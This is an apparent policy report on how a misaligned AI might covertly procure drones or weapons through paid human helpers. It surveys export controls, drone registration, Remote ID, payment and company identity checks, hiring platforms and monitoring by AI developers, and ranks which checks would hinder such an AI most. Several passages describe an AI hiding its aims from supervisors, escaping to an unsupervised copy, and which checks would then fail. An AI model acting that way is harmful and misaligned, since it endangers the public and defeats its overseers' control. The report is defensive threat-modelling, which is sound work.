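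The objection is persuasive for very capable systems but weaker for the less capable ones likely to come before them. An agent that can use email and a payment account may have no access to a military network and no skill at breaking into one. Commercial drones are cheap and openly sold, which is why groups without an air force turned to them. A weaker AI might try to buy them for the same reason.

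However, a system too weak to find a better route than buying drones may also be too weak to manage helpers in secret for months. Covert drone buying is therefore a serious danger only from systems that can manage the helpers but can't find a better route. Nobody knows how wide that range is or how quickly AI development will pass through it. It could be wide if persuasion and planning improve well before access to powerful networks becomes easy, and narrow if these abilities improve together.

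A weaker AI might also choose something simpler than a drone. The Russian services had explosives, trained officers and years of experience, yet much of their early sabotage was vandalism and basic arson. An organiser who has already found someone to commit a crime for money gains little from adding an aircraft, a pilot and a munition, unless the target is hard to reach otherwise. Measures that make it harder to hire people for violence would therefore address more of the danger than measures aimed at drones alone. Examples include quickly removing paid offers from messaging platforms and giving recruits easy ways to report them. These measures would also help against the human organisers who already recruit this way.

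## Export controls on drones and their parts, 1987 to 2026

Since 1987, governments have used export controls to limit who can obtain capable drones. An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. The first drone controls covered aircraft the size of missiles, and later ones covered smaller drones and some of their parts.

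Each control starts with a list of goods, most with a threshold such as a minimum range or flight time, so that officials can concentrate on the more capable aircraft. A company applies for a licence to export a listed item, naming the customer and the intended use. Officials can refuse, ask for written assurances or check how the item is used, sometimes after delivery. An exporter who ships without a licence risks a penalty, and a customer who resells the goods or uses them for something else may also face one.

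Suppose a mapping company in Turkey orders a survey drone that can fly for four hours and a camera drone that flies for 25 minutes from a Chinese manufacturer. Under rules in force since November 2026, the manufacturer needs a licence to export the survey drone and must tell the authorities who will use it and for what. It can normally export the camera drone without a licence.

Many governments also have a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the customer intends a forbidden use. It works only if somebody knows about the intended use, so it is much more useful where intelligence services share the names of suspect buyers with exporters.

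### The missile regime and its 300-kilometre line

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its stated aim today is to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 partner countries. The regime is voluntary, and its partners apply agreed guidelines and a common list of controlled items through their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

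The list has two categories. Category I includes drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and partners should almost always refuse to export them. Category II includes other complete drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. Partners have more freedom to approve exports of these, case by case.

A long-range one-way attack drone such as the Shahed is therefore in Category II. It flies far enough for Category I but carries only tens of kilograms. Quadcopters and FPV drones fly only a few kilometres and are in neither category. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that drones below both sets of thresholds are not MTCR-controlled. Some drones that spray liquids are controlled even below those thresholds, probably because they could spread chemical or biological agents.

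Partners are supposed to consider the risk that a listed item will fall into the hands of terrorists, but ordinary quadcopters aren't listed. The regime's catch-all control concerns only the delivery of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so it doesn't cover a quadcopter carrying a grenade.

The United States has loosened how it applies the regime. Since 2020 it has treated some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an unnamed official who told Reuters that the change would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform and argues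 that selective exports of American missiles and drones are "part of the solution". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could be used to justify looser rules for ballistic missiles.

That dispute is about large aircraft that governments sell to other governments, so it is almost irrelevant to a covert buyer with a few thousand dollars. The regime has also done little about Iran, the Houthis' main supplier, because Iran is not a partner. China is not a partner either, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines.

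### Flight time as the test for smaller drones

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It sets its threshold for civilian drones by flight time instead of range, and American and European rules adopted that threshold. The US version in the Federal Register (2026) covered drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they could stay airborne for at least an hour. It also covered those that could stay airborne for 30 to 60 minutes if they could take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour.

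An FPV drone that flies for about 15 minutes is well below this threshold. Many camera quadcopters are also below it, because they have small batteries or are not built for strong winds, but some professional models are above it. The threshold is based on performance, which is a poor guide to whether someone could misuse a drone at short range, since the quadcopters that bombed Mosul did not need to fly for an hour.

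In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security let American companies export drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar countries without a licence. It also eased exports of certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies. The bureau argued that comparable drones were widely available from foreign makers, and that consumers could now cheaply buy capabilities that had once given armies an advantage. It expected the changes to reduce licence applications by 30 a year. That number is tiny compared with the ordinary trade in drones, so the old rule can have had little effect on who owned them.

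A final rule in the Federal Register, effective from 13 August, went further. It raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight time to three hours, although controls on military users and uses still apply to drones with shorter flight times. According to the law firm Steptoe, the changes were meant to update the rules to match current commercial technology and help the American drone industry compete.

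The European Union combines the lists of Wassenaar, the MTCR and two other regimes into one list. Companies always need a licence to export a listed item from the EU, according to the software company AEB in *Check your material master* (2026). The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's summary of the update mentions chip-making equipment, special materials and jet-engine technology, but no change for drones.

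The regimes depend on consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. In a 2024 white paper, the European Commission looked for a way to add items that most members supported but a few had blocked, according to Mondaq. The University of Liège's European Studies Unit reported in *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* that the 2025 EU list included items on which the regimes could not agree unanimously. The EU could therefore add a dangerous new drone part without waiting for every Wassenaar country to agree.

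### China's controls since 2023

China's rules have the widest reach because China makes more drones than any other country. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the world consumer drone market, according to Paterson and Khalil. China first controlled drone exports in 2002, and in 2023 a commerce ministry spokesperson called such controls an "international norm", the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported.

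From September 2023 China required exporters to get permission to sell certain drone engines, payloads, radios and anti-drone systems abroad. It also placed temporary controls, meant to last two years, on some consumer drones and banned exports of any other civilian drone for military purposes, according to JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023). The temporary controls applied to drones much heavier than a typical camera quadcopter. The Turkish defence site TurDef gives the thresholds as at least 30 minutes of flight and either a take-off weight above 7 kilograms or an empty weight above 4 kilograms.

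The ministry dropped the temporary controls after one year. Fortune (2024) reported that it added infrared cameras, lasers for marking targets and precise motion sensors to the list at the same time. Later in 2024, China moved its drone controls into a single list of dual-use goods.

The broadest revision since then took effect on 18 November 2026. The state-run Global Times' *How China’s drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026) reported that the revision eased the rules for complete drones and tightened them for key parts. The announcement, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted, supports this description, although Western news reports described the revision as a tightening.

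Exporters of drones that fly for 30 minutes to three hours and can handle strong gusts may now register each shipment online instead of applying for a full licence. Drones that fly for three hours or more, or have a range of at least 300 kilometres, still need a licence. China and the United States both moved an important threshold to three hours within about three months of each other. The ministry said some formerly advanced products had become ordinary consumer goods, which was similar to the American bureau's reasoning.

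Most of the thresholds for parts are set for large aircraft. Electric motors are controlled only if they produce at least three kilowatts and turn slowly, and one-piece carbon-fibre propellers only if they are about a metre and a half across. Such parts are used in heavy cargo drones, not racing drones. The list also covers jet engines above a certain thrust.

Two entries could matter for smaller aircraft. One covers autopilots specially designed for drones and has no stated size limit, so its reach depends on what officials count as an autopilot. The other covers radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten drones, if the equipment is made for drones on the list. China also controls technology for flying listed drones in groups. Choussat saw no clear point at which to stop the production of drone swarms because their components are ordinary electronics. Equipment for coordinating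 many drones has far fewer buyers than the drones do, so licensing it is more practical.

The table summarises how the rules treat civilian models of the three kinds of drone. It leaves out drones designed as weapons, which governments put on separate, stricter lists.

| Rules | Commercial quadcopter | FPV drone | Long-range one-way attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Outside | Outside | Category II from 300 km |
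| Wassenaar and EU | Mostly outside, some professional models covered | Outside | Covered |
| United States since August 2026 | Outside unless it flies for three hours | Outside | Covered |
| China since November 2026 | Registration for some models | Outside, though some parts may be covered | Covered |

Chinese exporters must also state on the customs form whether a drone item is controlled. If its specifications are close to a control threshold, they must declare that it is not controlled. Customs officers can question the declaration and hold the goods while they check, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. This partly fixes a weakness from 2016, when a manufacturer could ship quadcopters to Dubai as "digital cameras" without giving anyone a reason to inspect them. Companies with a general licence, which covers repeated exports to regular customers, must report every six months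 who received the goods, what they were for and which route they took.

### Price, supply and diversion

It is too early to measure the effect of the November 2026 rules. El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026) forecast longer waits and higher costs for drone makers in Russia and Ukraine. The newspaper added that the rules are not an embargo and that their effect will depend largely on how many licences China grants.

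Ukraine welcomed the new rules, but its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said they covered "only part of what matters for Russian weapons", according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. The rules cover the jet engines in Russia's faster attack drones but omit several kinds of antennas, cameras and navigation parts that Ukrainian investigators have found in wreckage. Ukraine has given China details of these parts and their makers.

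The same article reports that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, about 12 times the 530 it fired in August. The November figure is a maximum, so the real increase may be much smaller. Ukraine's prime minister gave that figure two days before the Chinese rules took effect. If the rules work, production of these drones should slow once Russia has used up its stock of engines.

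The earlier Chinese controls did not prevent large sales to Russia. In April 2024, seven months after the 2023 controls took effect, unnamed US officials told the Associated Press that Chinese sales to Russia for use against Ukraine had surged. The exporters may not have broken the rules, since the goods may have been below the thresholds or China may have approved the sales. The evidence also comes from officials of a rival government, so it isn't neutral.

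There is better evidence that buyers change suppliers. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia increasingly uses Chinese components in place of parts it once imported from the West. Western controls probably caused much of this change, which took Russia time and effort but did not end its production. Chinese controls could do more, because China would be harder for Russia to replace than the West was.

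Containers of Chinese drone parts for the Houthis, some declared as car parts, were still reaching Yemen in 2025, two years after China extended its controls. A licence requirement is of little use if customs officers accept false labels. Opening a sample of shipments to sensitive destinations would make false labels riskier to use.

Russia and the Houthis have agents, money and trading companies for finding new suppliers. A small covert buyer has few of these, so a refused licence might stop its project. But it also needs far fewer parts, and most of what it needs is not on any export control list.

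### UN measures and the list aimed at Russia

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2370 in August 2017, a few weeks before Islamic State's drone campaign almost stopped. In it, the Council condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and encouraged governments to break up the networks that obtained them. UN bodies issued technical guidelines in 2022. At the end of 2023, the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the non-binding Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on terrorist use of drones.

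These measures depend on who the buyer is and have no thresholds, so they apply to a cheap quadcopter as much as to a large drone. That is an advantage over the export lists, but governments still have to decide what sellers must check and record, and they have to recognise the buyer. A misaligned AI would not be on any list of terrorist organisations, and neither would a helper with no record.

The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up the shared high-priority list to keep Western parts, mostly electronics, out of Russian weapons, including drones. The list consists of 50 customs codes. Companies should check orders under these codes carefully even when the customer is in a third country, because traders there may send the goods on to Russia. Sudden growth in a third country's imports under one of these codes can reveal a state that buys in bulk, but not someone who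 buys a few circuit boards.

### American limits on foreign drones

Some recent US restrictions on drones have different aims from export controls. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, announced a ban on most new foreign-made drones and critical components. The ban is meant to protect American data and reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. People can still legally use drones they already own. In August 2026 the US government imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on drones, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government.

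Since 5 August 2026, China has reviewed every export of listed drones and parts to the United States case by case, without the usual simplified procedures. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) gave national security and non-proliferation as the reasons. The Business Times' *China hits back at US tech curbs with tighter drone export rules* (2026) described the measure as retaliation for American trade restrictions. Retaliation better fits the measure's timing and the fact that it targets only the United States.

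Together, these measures may reduce the supply of cheap drones in the United States more than any rule written to stop terrorists, but they would still be a weak obstacle to a covert buyer. If a tariff doubled the price of a $500 FPV drone, someone who wanted five would pay an extra $2,500. The buyer could also choose an American model, which the ban doesn't cover. Paterson and Khalil add that the FCC's action against DJI has no effect in other countries and may hamper American police and rescue services that depend on the company's drones.

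### An AI whose helpers buy locally

Export controls would do almost nothing against a misaligned AI whose helpers bought a few quadcopters in the country where it meant to use them, because the controls apply when goods leave a country. In the European Union, even a purchase in one member country for use in another generally needs no licence. Some members keep their own control lists, but these apply to exports that leave the EU's customs territory, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Police forces in member countries therefore need to share reports of suspicious sales, because the goods will not pass through customs.

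An honest importer has often brought the drones across a border before the final buyer purchases them. When the Dubai company ordered its quadcopters, even a diligent licensing officer could have asked only about the company, not about the shop customers who later paid cash. Checks on final buyers therefore have to happen at the point of sale.

American export rules also cover re-exports of some goods and certain transfers within the foreign country that received them, so a customer there may need permission before selling a controlled drone to somebody else. This helps with expensive aircraft whose owners keep records. An ordinary quadcopter is not a controlled item, so its resale needs no such permission.

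An AI could also break export law without shipping anything, because the controls cover software and technical knowledge. Sending controlled designs for a long-range drone to a helper in another country would be an export. Customs officers don't inspect emails, so AI developers and the companies that host AI systems are better placed to notice such a transfer. They could include controlled drone technology in the monitoring they already do for weapons-related requests.

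Controls would be a bigger obstacle if the AI wanted long-range aircraft. Suitable engines and many complete drones are on the control lists, and a foreign supplier would have to tell its government who the customer was and how the goods would be used. An AI could write a convincing application, so licensing officials, like sellers, should rely on facts they can check, such as whether the company has premises. A false statement on an application is usually an offence in itself, so investigators can act on it before proving that an attack was planned.

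Governments could lower the thresholds to cover every drone that can carry a grenade, since the present lists miss nearly all the aircraft that non-state groups without a sponsor have used. But officials would then have to process applications for huge numbers of mostly harmless cameras and toys, and would have less time for the few applications that mattered. Export controls would still not cover domestic purchases. A general lowering is also very unlikely, because China and the United States are both moving in the other direction.

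Governments would make better use of export law by keeping the lists short and concentrating on parts that few hobbyists need, such as small jet engines and equipment for controlling many drones at once. They could also require exporters to pass serial numbers to their distributors, which would support the sales records that tracing depends on.

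## Checks on sellers, buyers and payments

Export rules do not apply when a helper buys a drone in a local shop. The helper may still have to give the seller a name, register as an operator or pay from an account that a bank monitors. Some of these checks are law and others are only proposals. Governments designed almost all of them for human buyers.

### Serial numbers and drone registers

If a shop records each drone's serial number and the buyer's name, investigators can trace a wrecked drone to its buyer, which they could not do at the shop in Dubai. Some governments require such records, but in other countries they are still only recommended.

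The records help mainly after an attack, but they could also make helpers harder to hire. A helper who has to show identification to buy a drone knows that the police can trace it to him, and may ask more questions about who wants it.

A shop can't record a drone's serial number if it isn't marked anywhere. When the drone-tracking company SkySafe tested several brands in early 2024, one EXO model had no serial number on its packaging, body or controller (ASDNews, 2024). This was only one model, but governments could prevent the problem at the border. Paterson and Khalil want governments to ban the import and sale of drones without working safety features, and to verify compliance themselves instead of relying on manufacturers. A readable serial number could be one of the conditions for import and sale. Private resale is a second gap, and requiring people to report a change of owner would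 narrow it.

Registers of drone operators are more common. In the UK, anyone responsible for a camera drone of 100 grams or more must register with the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The threshold was 250 grams until January 2026, and lowering it extended the requirement to an estimated half a million pilots, according to DroneXL (2026). The EU had more than two million registered operators by the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026).

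These registers list people, and a British operator can use the same number for every drone he flies. The register therefore does not show when someone has just bought ten drones. Police could detect such a purchase if shops recorded the operator number with each sale.

### Remote ID

Remote ID is a signal that identifies a drone while it flies, much as a number plate identifies a car. In Britain it carries the operator's number, the drone's serial number, and the positions of the drone and its pilot, according to the CAA. It contains no names, and only the CAA and organisations it authorises can link the operator's number to a person.

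| Place | Already law | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Remote ID for most drones | A Homeland Security app for police |
| United Kingdom | Remote ID for most new classes of drone since January 2026 | Older and home-built camera drones of 100 grams or more, from January 2028 |
| European Union | Registration of most operators, Remote ID for many drones | A proposal to extend both to all drones above 100 grams |
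| China | Since May 2026, new standards under which drones do not work before activation and report to the authorities throughout each flight | |

Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025) describes the Chinese activation rule as part of a real-name registration system. A similar draft rule from the EU's aviation safety agency would prevent a drone from taking off until its owner had entered a valid operator number. DroneXL reports that the first changes could apply from mid-2028 but that the full system is unlikely to work before 2031. The Commission had promised a formal proposal by the third quarter of 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, but in September Outlook India's *EU Commission Chief Von der Leyen Calls For Joint Counter-Drone Response* still described it as a plan.

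The best evidence on how Remote ID works in practice comes from an American university study of more than 6,000 drone flights. Sensors picked up the signal reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles. McNabb (2025) reports in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting.

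Those figures weaken one of the main arguments for the system. Paterson and Khalil expect police to be able to treat an unidentified drone near a sensitive site as potentially hostile. But if two-thirds of hobby drones send no identifying signal, police can infer almost nothing about the pilot from a missing one. The argument will become stronger as more owners comply.

Police also need to know how to read the signal. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that American state, local and tribal forces knew little about Remote ID. The Federal Aviation Administration has since built a system that gives authorised users registration data, and demonstrated an application to police in March 2026. GAO still lists its recommendation on the Homeland Security app as open.

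Even a well-trained officer would have little time during an attack, because an FPV drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers a mile in about 36 seconds. Remote ID is more likely to help earlier, if a pilot repeatedly practises near the same place.

DroneXL objects that hostile operators will never register, so the authorities will end up with a database of law-abiding hobbyists. This is largely right about people who know they are planning an attack, but less convincing about a misaligned AI's helpers, because someone who thinks he is buying a camera drone for a film company has no reason to avoid the register. His entry would lead investigators to him as the first person in the chain, though perhaps not to the pilot.

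### Identity checks on companies

Buyers often need to order chemicals or specialised parts through a company. Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity before taking up the post, according to Companies House, the company registrar. Existing directors had a year to comply, as did people with significant control. Significant control usually means holding more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, according to the law firm CMS's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. Officials expected six to seven million people to verify by mid-November 2026, according to PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout*.

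Islamic State's buyers registered Advance Technology Global in 2015 with invented directors, who should not pass such a check. The network's older companies had real directors, who probably would pass. A misaligned AI could therefore still use a front company if it persuaded a real person to be the named director, but that person would become another witness. Companies House (2025) also expects verification to make it easier to link one person's directorships, which would help investigators who had found one front company look for others.

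The first phase of verification at Companies House left out corporate directors and limited partnerships, according to BBF's *New Companies House rules*. Including them would close an obvious gap. Verification will matter much less for stopping someone from buying a few quadcopters, since nobody needs a company to do that.

### Banks, payment firms and sellers

Anti-money-laundering laws in most countries require banks and many payment firms to identify their customers, find out who owns corporate customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicions to a national authority, even without proof of a crime.

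Payment records have exposed one drone-buying network, Sujan's. Transfers to helpers could expose a misaligned AI in the same way, particularly if one account pays many strangers in different towns for odd jobs. But delivery companies make similar payments, so banks are more likely to help investigators follow a lead than to find the first one.

A bank also sees only its own customers. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing with one another, but sharing is voluntary. Cryptocurrency can move between private wallets without passing through a bank, which makes checks important at the exchanges where people turn it into ordinary money.

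Drone sellers have fewer duties than banks. The EU rule that requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours covers explosive precursors but not drones. A similar duty for drone distributors would be most useful for bulk orders and for parts that few hobbyists need. The front companies, false names and proxy buyers that Conflict Armament Research traced can make a single order look normal, so the reports should go to one national office that can compare them.

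### AI agents that pay

No major legal system treats an AI as a person who can own money or open a bank account. An AI agent therefore spends from an account that belongs to a person or company, and the bank has usually checked that owner's identity. However, the owner may not know what the agent is buying.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses signed records of what the user authorised, so that a seller or bank can check a purchase against them. This industry standard is voluntary, but a law could require every paying agent to identify itself as software and carry a number that leads to a verified owner. The law could also require the owner to approve the first payment to each recipient. That would interrupt an agent each time it tried to pay a new helper, even if nobody had recognised what the job was for.

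The approval rule would be less effective if the agent persuaded a helper to pay from his own account and repaid him later. The repayment would still go to someone new, so the rule should cover transfers to individuals as well as purchases from shops.

Liability is less settled. Ordinary civil and criminal law can already apply to someone who lets an agent cause harm, but it may be hard to prove what he knew or should have done. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made some claims over AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025. Making owners responsible for their agents' payments, unless somebody had taken over the account, would give them a reason to set spending limits. This rule would have little effect on an agent that had escaped its owner's control.

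### AI agents that hire

Platforms for casual work often know more about the worker than about whoever is paying. Since 2023, EU tax rules have required platforms to collect names and tax details from people who sell services through them, but not from the requesters who pay for those services. On RentAHuman, many requesters wanted proof of the worker's identity, but the site's labels did not reliably show who or what was hiring.

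A better rule would require platforms to verify the person or company behind each requester and to show workers whether software posted the job. Platforms could also have staff review any job that involves collecting or forwarding sensitive goods before posting it. Nobody has shown how well these proposals would work.

These checks would also push some recruitment elsewhere. Russian intelligence services already find saboteurs through messaging apps, where there may be no job listing to review. Even so, a platform that turned away unverified requesters would remove the easiest way to reach thousands of people who have already said they will work for strangers.

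### Monitoring by AI developers

The company that runs an AI model may be able to see the search for a supplier, the messages to a helper and the plan that connects them, while a shop sees only one order and a bank only one account. A single procurement request can look like ordinary business, so reviewers would be more likely to detect covert procurement if they looked at an agent's work over several weeks.

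The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Both rules mainly cover serious harm or danger that has already become apparent. If a model bought two drones but hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report it.

A specific duty to report credible attempts to obtain weapons, whether started by a user or by the model itself, would fill this gap. The threshold for reporting would need to be high enough to exclude novelists, hobbyists and weapons researchers. Developers could also tell one another which accounts they had closed over such attempts, so that the same user or agent could not simply switch to another company's model.

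A system that can hide its aims from its supervisors may also hide what its messages are for. Monitoring also cannot cover a copy outside the developer's control. Better protection of model files would reduce the risk of such a copy, as would identity checks by companies that rent out computing power.

### Illustration: one million lawful purchases

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose people in a country make a million lawful drone purchases a year, and a check wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them. Somebody then has to review 5,000 lawful purchases each year.

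Suppose also that covert buyers make another 20 purchases, and that the check flags half of them. Reviewers then have 5,010 alerts, of which ten, or about one in 500, involve covert buyers. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A country could easily afford that, but it could not sensibly send police to 5,000 homes, so the first response has to be cheap, such as a question from the seller.

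A second source of information improves the result. Suppose a payment firm runs its own check with the same error rates, and reviewers look only at purchases that both checks flag. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms falls to 25 (0.005 × 0.005 × 1,000,000). The two checks together would catch five covert purchases, a quarter of the total, so one alert in six would be real.

This is one reason to pool information across sellers and payment firms. However, 15 of the 20 covert purchases then go unnoticed instead of ten. Reviewers can miss fewer by treating double alerts as urgent and still asking a simple question about single alerts. There would probably also be more than 25 false alarms, since a farming cooperative that buys many drones and pays from a new account could set off both checks.

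### Illustration: five transactions and fifty

Suppose each transaction in a plot has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of *n* transactions does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for five transactions and 64 per cent for 50. A buyer who needs only a few drones therefore has a much better chance of staying hidden than one who has to supply a campaign.

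Transactions are rarely independent. The same person may use the same account and cover story each time, and a story that satisfied the first seller will probably satisfy the next. Suppose half of all buyers are careful, with a 0.5 per cent risk of being caught per transaction, and half are careless, with a 3.5 per cent risk. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of catching a buyer who makes 50 transactions falls to about 53 per cent. The chance for five transactions hardly changes. A large number of purchases is therefore a less reliable protection than the simple formula suggests, because the buyers who remain uncaught are mostly the careful ones.

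Pooling sales records can make detection more likely. If a buyer places 50 orders with 50 shops, each shop sees one ordinary sale, but a national office with the pooled records could be alerted when more than ten orders went to one address. The Houthi front company bought from several Chinese manufacturers, so its order looked smaller to each seller than it was.

The office would never notice a buyer who placed five orders. If it lowered the threshold to four, it would get reports about schools, flying clubs and film crews every day. It also needs a way to connect the orders. If several helpers buy under their own names, the link may be the account that repays them, so the office should be able to ask payment firms as well as shops. No trial has compared pooled checks on drone purchases with checks by single sellers, so the case for pooling rests on this reasoning and on past investigations.

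### Privacy, cost and displacement

A national record of drone purchases would contain mostly the names of people who have done nothing wrong. Britain's Remote ID system is a reasonable model for protecting their privacy, because anybody can receive the number but only authorised bodies can look up the name. Purchase records could work in the same way, with a fixed date for deletion and a log of every search.

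In July 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, supported the Commission's plan but wanted measures to be proportionate and respect privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to bolster drone defences as threats to airspace rise*. The EESC's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* also asks for an assessment of the costs for smaller operators. Recording serial numbers may be more work for a small shop, which may have to type each one by hand, than for a large retailer that can add a field to its sales software.

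The burden would also fall unevenly on customers. A hobbyist might have to register once, but a farmer or surveyor who replaces drones every season could set off the same alert every year. Sellers could exempt regular business customers after checking their premises, and repeat the check periodically so that a front company could not rely on an old approval. The EU draft already moves in this direction by tightening the rules for small camera drones and reducing paperwork for some professional operators, including those who fly large agricultural drones.

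Beijing has gone much further. It banned drone sales in May 2026 and possession of drones or their key components from 15 November, according to Associated Press' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026). The Straits Times' *Drone owners rush to offload devices ahead of Beijing ban* reported that one hobbyist who sold five drones complained that the rush to sell had cut prices by as much as 40 per cent. The city also offered to send people's drones free of charge to other places, where the rules are looser. That may protect Beijing, but it doesn't reduce the number of drones in China.

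Buyers can also order from sellers elsewhere. Paterson and Khalil warn that manufacturers may design for the least restrictive market and sell to customers in stricter countries through online shops. Beijing can fine online shops up to 100,000 yuan for selling drones to customers in the city, according to OKDIARIO's *Adiós a los drones en Pekín*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which sets product rules for drones, also covers distance selling. Any new duty to record serial numbers should cover it too, or local shops that comply will lose customers to websites that keep no such records.

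### Which checks would hinder an AI most

The ranking below is a judgement about a misaligned AI that has to pay and instruct people. It assumes each check works reasonably well, including those that are still proposals.

| Rank | Check | Status | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity checks on payment accounts, with owner approval for an agent's new payees | Account checks are law, agent rules are voluntary or proposed | Nearly every purchase and helper requires a payment |
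| 2 | Monitoring and reporting by AI developers | Monitoring is mostly voluntary, some incident reporting is law | The developer may see the whole plan, but only on systems it controls |
| 3 | Suspicious-order reports to a shared office | Law for precursors in the EU, proposed for drones | Useful for munitions and bulk orders, weak for a few drones |
| 4 | Verification of requesters on hiring platforms | Mostly proposed | Makes strangers harder to reach, but recruiters can move to messaging apps |
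| 5 | Serial-number records at retail | Law in some countries | Leads to a helper, usually after an attack |
| 6 | Identity checks on company directors | Law in the UK | Exposes invented directors, but a small buyer needs no company |
| 7 | Drone registration and Remote ID | Law in many countries | Identifies cooperative owners, often only once the drone is flying |

Owner approval ranks only slightly above developer monitoring. Monitoring could stop a plot earlier than any other check, and it is the only one that might reveal the AI's purpose before a helper has done anything. It ranks second because the danger arises when supervision has already failed to detect the system's aims. Owner approval does not depend on recognising those aims, because an owner only has to notice a payment to someone he has never heard of.

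Suspicious-order reports rank third because a small attack would not need an unusually large order. They should rank higher for a long campaign, because the office receiving them would have more orders to compare.

The ranking would change if the AI had copied itself to a computer that nobody supervised. Developer monitoring would then rank last, and owner approval would fail too unless the agent still depended on an account whose owner was paying attention. Most of the checking would fall to banks, sellers and hiring platforms, which could not see the plan behind the transactions.
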